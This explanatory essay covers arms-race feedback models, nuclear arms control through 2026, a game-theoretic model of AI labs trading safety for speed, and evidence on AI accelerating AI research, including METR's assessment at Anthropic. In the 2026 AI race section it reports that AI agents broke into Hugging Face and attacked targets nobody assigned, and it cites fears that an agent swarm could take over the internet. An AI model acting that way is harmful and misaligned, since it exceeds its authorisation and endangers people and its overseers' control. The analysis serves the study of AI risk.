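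Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, set out the best-known model of an arms race in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939). Let *x* and *y* be two countries' levels of armament, usually measured by military spending. They change over time as follows:

*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy*/*dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The last terms, *g* and *h*, represent standing grievances, which would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

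Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first country adds more until the extra cost balances the extra fear, which happens once it has added *k*/*a*. The second country responds to each of those units with *l*/*b* of its own, so the original unit comes back as *kl*/(*ab*). This is the feedback factor for the whole loop, and it is below 1 only if

*ab* > *kl*

When this condition holds, the first country settles at (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*). Grievances therefore affect the level at which the race settles, but they don't determine whether it does.

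In the table, both countries start at 20, with *a* = *b* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 10, and adjust once a year.

| Year | Weak reactions (*k* = *l* = 0.3) | Strong reactions (*k* = *l* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 26 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 | 93 |
| 10 | 47 | 211 |
| 20 | 50 | 707 |

With weak reactions, *kl* (0.09) is less than *ab* (0.25), so each country settles at 50. That is still 2.5 times the 20 it would keep if it ignored the other. With strong reactions, *kl* is 0.36, which exceeds *ab*, so the race continues until war, bankruptcy or a change of mind stops it.

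Goodwill can turn a runaway race into one with a tipping point. If *g* and *h* are both −10 in the strong case, two countries keep arming if they both start at 110, but disarm completely if they both start at 90.

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined military spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If both sides react alike, the yearly increases should form a straight line when plotted against total spending, and they very nearly did. The line reaches zero increase at a total of about £194 million, so according to the model, spending would have fallen if it had started only a little over £5 million lower. But four yearly increases from one arms race are far too little evidence for that conclusion.

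Later researchers had more data and found less evidence of an arms race. In *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy* (1975), Hans Rattinger found that bureaucratic habit explained the military budgets of NATO and Warsaw Pact countries better than the other alliance's spending did. Thomas Cusack and Michael Don Ward reached a similar conclusion in 1981 about the United States, the Soviet Union and China. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), Paul Dunne and Ron Smith found that results depended heavily on the method and the period, and that India and Pakistan were among the more convincing examples of an arms race.

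These tests may miss some reactions, because Western analysts had to estimate Soviet spending and a country can answer a rival by buying different weapons without spending more. Still, if ministries mostly take last year's budget and add a little, *k* and *l* are small and a runaway is unlikely. But one side's restraint then also has little effect on the other. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviet Union built weapons whether America was building them or cutting back.

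### When firmness provokes and when weakness does

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The political scientist Robert Jervis asked what leaders think their rivals want and compared two models of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

In the spiral model, both countries only want to be safe. One builds missiles to discourage an attack, and the other can't tell that the motive is defensive, so it builds some too. The first country's leaders know that they are peaceful and assume that everyone else knows it, so they conclude that the other side has no innocent reason to arm. Threats make this worse, and the remedy is reassurance. Many historians have described the approach to war in 1914 this way.

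In the deterrence model, one country really is aggressive and looking for weakness, so concessions make the situation worse and the remedy is firmness. For example, Britain and France agreed at Munich in 1938 to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and Germany invaded Poland a year later.

The two models differ in the sign of one link. If one side's arms make the other more aggressive, both links are positive and the loop is reinforcing, whereas if they make the other more cautious, one link is negative and the loop is balancing. A government that relies on the wrong model will therefore choose a harmful policy.

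Jervis thought the right model depended on the rival's intentions, which leaders often misread because they fit new evidence to what they already believe. For example, people who favour firmness credit a threat if the rival then backs down, but say the rival was hostile all along if it arms instead.

One side can learn more about its rival at little risk by announcing a small concession in advance, making it and seeing whether the rival returns it. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this in 1962. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. They kept testing underground, so each gave up fairly little.

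### How nuclear arsenals grew, shrank and lost their limits

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The American arsenal peaked at over 31,000 in the late 1960s and the Soviet one at over 40,000 in the mid-1980s, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi (2026). The Soviet stockpile grew for more than 15 years after the American one peaked, which is hard to explain if each side simply matched the other's numbers. The totals don't reflect all of the competition, though, because the United States was retiring short-range weapons while fitting several warheads to each long-range missile.

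The first treaties redirected the arms race as much as they slowed it. In 1972 the superpowers froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both put more warheads on each missile. They also restricted missile defences, because defences on one side would have given the other a reason to build more missiles. Actual cuts came later, with a 1987 treaty that abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and a 1991 treaty that limited long-range forces. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

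By then the Cold War was ending and the Soviet economy was failing. In Richardson's terms, grievances had fallen and the burden of cost had risen, so arsenals would probably have shrunk without any treaty. Inspections still helped, because a government that can count its rival's missiles doesn't have to plan for the largest number the rival might have.

The last treaty of this kind, New START, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 18*. Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That month, the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported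 in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits. Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and no talks were under way.

SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks weapons, estimates that 9,745 of the world's 12,187 nuclear warheads were in military stockpiles in January, and 4,012 of those were deployed. The total is still falling, but only because America and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. It also thinks armed forces keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, so the kind of false alarm that Sagan studied could still happen even in a rivalry that has settled.

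China's growing arsenal could make the balance less stable. Suppose three countries each react to both of the others with a strength of 0.3, as in the weak case above. Any two of them alone would settle at 50, but when all three arm, each faces the equivalent of one rival at 0.6, and they follow the runaway column. Russia and China, however, do not seem to be arming mainly against each other at present. If they react only to America, and America reacts to both, the feedback factor is 0.72 and the race settles. The gain on an American build-up is then about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when America has only one rival.

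The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable. China has little reason to accept equal limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the others have over 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). President Trump said that China had offered to stop building if America gave up 2,000 weapons, and called that "a hard thing". Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This is a small sign of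 movement, though the Arms Control Association does not report that China has dropped the demand.

### Trading safety for speed

An arms race can go on for decades, but a race to invent something may end when one side finishes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

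Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, this gives *s* = 1, so both teams take every precaution.

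If each team learns its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by taking risks, because it has little chance of winning safely. With the same numbers, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety level, *s*, until the runner-up no longer gains by going lower. This happens when *s* equals the leader's advantage divided by the enmity, *e*. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one who is 1 ahead can be completely safe.

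The table gives the overall chance of disaster from their formulas when *µ* is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, knowledge increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when taking a risk would benefit them. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, and so does having fewer teams in these examples. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They acknowledge that secrecy, which would limit what teams know about one another, can make trust harder to build.

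These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, all teams are equally hostile, and no team can bind itself to a safety level or check anyone else's. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that teams need some safety to make a working product, and suggested adding a government regulator. Cruise's loss of its licence supports both points, at least for failures that customers and officials can see before it is too late.

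The model also assumes that teams without information about capabilities still know their true range, whereas real rivals may overestimate each other out of fear. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, it had cut its estimate of existing launchers to between 10 and 25, but the United States had already sped up its own missile programme. Better information would have calmed that race. The effect of information also depends on what a government or company learns. News that a rival is close behind may encourage haste, while proof that the rival is taking precautions may make it safer to do the same.

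### The AI race in 2026

AI companies have strong reasons to hurry. Investors pay for growth, customers can switch to a better model, and each company can say that a less careful one would take its place. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", as Veiga reported.

A few days after Coxon announced his resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger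 if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer.

Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He also proposed that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Limiting speed is harder because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back, so companies would need government support.

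Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Evaluators could tell rivals whether a company was keeping its promises, which no team in Armstrong's model can know. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw its weaknesses and still acted too late, so evaluators also need someone with the power to respond quickly.

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start".

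The pressure to go faster was just as visible that day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent and was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a value of over $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could make confident safety decisions, but delaying the sale does not require it to delay its models.

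Competition can also spread good practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says that once a few had done so, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This reinforcing loop favours safety, though the evidence for its strength comes from Amodei, who benefits from the story. He concedes that the loop works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

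By November, Dario Amodei was proposing laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development to prevent AI from fully taking it over. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that OpenAI also wanted to pace development, but he complained that Amodei asserted, without much argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

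### Agreements and controls between countries

Governments have mostly agreed to talk. In September Trump and Xi approved a channel for reporting AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning doesn't commit China to anything, but it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreigners would be, because Chinese officials read *Qiushi* for guidance.

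The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks would help rivals trust one another, but the list includes no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

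The United States is trying to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed licences for these chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

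Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to keep US export controls on chips while talking to China about AI safety. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in 2025 and argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

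Armstrong's model allows for either result. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls increase its lead to 0.5 and change nothing else, it can take every precaution, a safety level of 1. If they also raise enmity to 1, its safety level falls to 0.5, lower than before the controls. Nobody has measured these quantities for America and China. A larger lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to take more precautions, and controls can slow one side without getting both to agree to restraint.

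### How to recognise restraint

Mutual restraint would require each side to give something up, and one side's restraint would have to depend on the other's. For example, a company might hold back a finished model to do more safety work, and its rivals might then take longer over their own models instead of rushing to win its customers. A delay alone would be weak evidence of restraint because it could come from a chip shortage or a failed training run, just as a steady military budget may reflect habit more than a wish for peace. Osgood's method would help, because if a company announced its conditions beforehand, it would be easier to tell a rival's response from a coincidence.

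To agree on limits, rivals also need something they can count. Treaties could limit missiles because satellites and inspectors could find them. AI companies might agree to limit the computing power used in training or the share of research that AI does, or to set a minimum time for testing before release. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, so checking compliance would require people or monitoring equipment inside.

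Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and an early test of whether rivalry settles will be whether its main rivals give evaluators the same access. Between countries, the incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. If Amodei is right about what a swarm of agents could do within a year, a similar delay in agreeing limits would be far too long.

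## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to sustain itself?

One of Amodei's reasons for slowing the race was that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. This creates a reinforcing loop, because a better model makes researchers more productive, which helps them build an even better one. In 2026, economists and outside evaluators began trying to measure the loop's strength.

### Why automating research may not be enough

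In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects that machines could take over all the research without causing an explosion, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and later ones may take far more work.

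Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another. If 1 per cent more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3. The quantity that matters for AI is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell about 700-fold.

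If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before, where *E* is the elasticity of each year's improvement in algorithms to the level they have already reached. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| *E* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
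| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.4 years | 4.0 years | 22.6 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 0.87 years | 0.57 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

With *E* at 1.2, progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If nothing limited it, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so something outside the model would have to stop it.

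This threshold is different from *f* = 1. When *f* is below 1, the total change settles at a finite size, as withdrawals do in a mild bank run. Algorithms can still improve without limit when *E* is below 1, but their growth rate falls.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones has an elasticity well below 1, and companies have kept progress steady by hiring ever more researchers. AI adds a second route from past discoveries to new ones, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find the next algorithms. The strengths of the two routes add, so together they could raise *E* above 1 even if neither could alone.

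### Three numbers to multiply

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that researchers can compare it with data. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and the computing power they use. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

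Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. Scores have risen by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. (The base of natural logarithms is about 2.7, and using it simplifies the algebra.) Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise scores as much as more computing power does, so the third number is also 6.5.

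Nobody has a good measurement of the middle number, so the paper calculates the value needed to meet the condition. That value is 1/6.5, which means each point on the index must add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

They make a rough comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold speed-up is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087), so the strength of the whole loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. For the loop's strength to reach 1, the speed-up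 would need to be nearly twelvefold.

### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and changing a single input can reverse its result. Their figure for algorithms comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first and largest stage of training. They also list two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold and tenfold improvement a year. The table shows how strong the loop is under each estimate, for a fourfold and a twofold speed-up.

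| Speed-up over 16 points | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 3.5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the loop rises to about 1.2 and acceleration is already self-sustaining, but the loop falls to 0.28 if the speed-up is only twofold. A moderate error in one number can therefore change whether the model predicts self-sustaining acceleration, a sensitivity it shares with Roe and Baker's climate feedbacks.

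The twofold row is worth taking seriously because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working four times as fast doesn't produce four times as much research. In one common formula, research output is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone then multiplies output by only about 2.1.

In the tenfold column, the return to research would be 2.1 if effort still tripled each year, but only 1 if effort also grew tenfold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may be growing much faster than before.

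An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's staff now informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from newer internal models. If the rise from fourfold to twelvefold took fewer than about 7 points, the loop would be above 1 for the newest models, even with algorithms improving only threefold a year.

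That calculation relies on the staff's own estimates of the speed-up, and there are good reasons to doubt them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that AI helps as much as letting staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. It thought so large an effect very unlikely. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that each engineer produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

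Controlled trials are more trustworthy than surveys, but the spread of AI has made them harder to run. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with software developers, the sample probably lacked the most enthusiastic AI users, and participants left out tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR concluded that it had probably underestimated the benefit of AI.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

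The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

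METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which covers unreleased models as well as public ones. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

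Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the central estimate of 1.9 times, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

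It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life". This fits the poor results of the agents that Kapoor and Narayanan's team assigned to open-ended research. AI can greatly speed up a project while people still choose what to try.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's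 work.

The access did show the public how far a company's published statement can differ from its private one. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

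### Faster progress is not the same as accelerating progress

The pace of progress can double even when the loop is well below the threshold. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop with a constant strength *L* below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *L*), provided that researchers and computing power keep growing at their old rates. This is the gain formula with a growth rate in place of a total. A loop of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace and holds it there, while a loop of 1.2 doubles it and then keeps raising it. The two can't be distinguished from one measurement of the pace, though a doubling within a year is faster than expected from a weak loop that takes several years to have its full effect.

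Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why AI must speed up researchers much more than it speeds up overall progress. Models also improve through training compute, whose growth has not sped up, so for the overall pace of progress to double, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling or tripling the pace of discovery takes four to nine times as much labour. When researchers make discoveries faster, further discoveries also become harder sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers very roughly ten times as fast.

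She thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main reason for doubt is that, by her own arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up of the researchers has only doubled the pace of progress. Doubling it again would need another large jump in AI's contribution, and METR's data can't show whether the next models will provide it.

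In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) says the assessment strongly suggests that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raises the chance that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. He finds the link from capability to research labour much stronger than he had expected. The next link, from labour to total research effort, looks only a little stronger, because a shortage of computing power could still limit research later. He concludes that self-sustaining acceleration "could go either way". Even without it, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society could not handle.

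### Other explanations for the doubling

Some of Anthropic's acceleration may not come from AI helping its researchers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier jump of about 90 per cent in the best models' rate of improvement to April 2024, around the time that companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the jump. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, points out that it came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic might simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

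This is a serious rival explanation because it accounts for the size of the change, and METR suspected other causes in late 2025. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined. It implies a single step up in pace with no further acceleration, so the next year of scores should help decide between the two accounts. METR says it saw stronger evidence for AI's role than it could publish, but outsiders cannot compare that evidence with nostalgebraist's account.

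Another possible explanation for the acceleration is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out only the computing power used to train models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines the computing power used for testing. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computers to test them. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to below 50 per cent.

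If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's evidence on bottlenecks is weaker too. Davidson reasons that progress doubled when labour grew faster but computing power didn't, so a lack of computers can't be as strict a limit as some economists believe. But if computing power for experiments also grew faster, that limit has not yet been properly tested. The extra computers would still be part of a feedback loop if Anthropic bought them because AI had made them more useful. That loop depends on money and chips, though, and governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas.

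### What could hold the loop back

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats this as one of two central findings, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, the untested ideas add little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

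Some discoveries also help only in very large models. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had been improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this limit with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing unless training compute also increases. However, researchers may have found methods suited to large models only because they expected models to grow, and they might find other methods if growth stopped.

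Data could be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering poor text out of training data seems to help only once, but companies may be able to keep producing good practice tasks for models. AI could help design those tasks, which would turn a bottleneck into another reinforcing loop.

A burst of progress may run out even without any shortage. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit if AI can make only some stages of training cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call these bursts growth spurts. The loop's gain can be above 1 for part of a spurt and then drop below it.

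Political opposition to data centres forms a balancing loop, since faster AI progress brings more construction and therefore more objections from neighbours. Local protests got at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the last three years total $85 billion. That is small next to OpenAI's commitments of about $1.4 trillion, so the loop would have to become much stronger to slow the industry substantially.

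*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds delay to this kind of model. A laboratory benefits from a better AI model only once its researchers are using it, so each round of a loop above 1 may still take many months. The paper must also account for several laboratories at once, because one company's discovery can speed up its rivals.

### Narrow and broad abilities

AI progress might speed up on some tasks but not others. Cunningham and colleagues call an ability narrow if it helps to improve algorithms and broad if it matters to the wider economy. Only narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to run. Tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, would benefit most. Work that depends on judgement, or on data that is slow to collect, could lag far behind.

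METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its evidence would look much the same whether or not AI's speed-up of AI research was sustaining itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also gives reason for caution. Three of its four measures showed faster progress among reasoning models, but the fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

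A narrow acceleration would threaten most jobs less than a broad one, and it would give the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe more time. It would still not be safe. Hacking is the sort of ability that would improve early, because a program can check immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. An advanced narrow system might also discover how to learn from very few examples, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress.

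### The loop through revenue and investment

This section has so far treated computing power as an outside input, but AI companies buy more of it when they earn more. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the chips and data that make the next models better. In early 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was by then growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

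In a paper published in April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues showed how to combine this loop with the one inside the laboratory. Acceleration can sustain itself even if neither loop's strength exceeds 1. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues give, this happens once the strengths of the separate channels add up to more than 1.

Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on salaries and the rest on computing, and its computing power grows in proportion to its budget. Each 1 per cent that a point on the index adds to the budget then contributes about 0.065 through bigger training runs and 0.043 through more research. Added to the laboratory loop of 0.56, these contributions bring the total to 1 when a point adds about 4 per cent to the budget. With the weaker laboratory loop of 0.28, it takes about 7 per cent.

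Those figures would not be hard to reach. If revenue tripled while scores rose by 16 points, it would grow by about 7 per cent per point. But much of that growth comes from customers finding uses for abilities that models already had, and much of the spending is funded by investors who expect future returns. If those investors lost confidence in the way Minsky described, budgets could fall while models were still improving.

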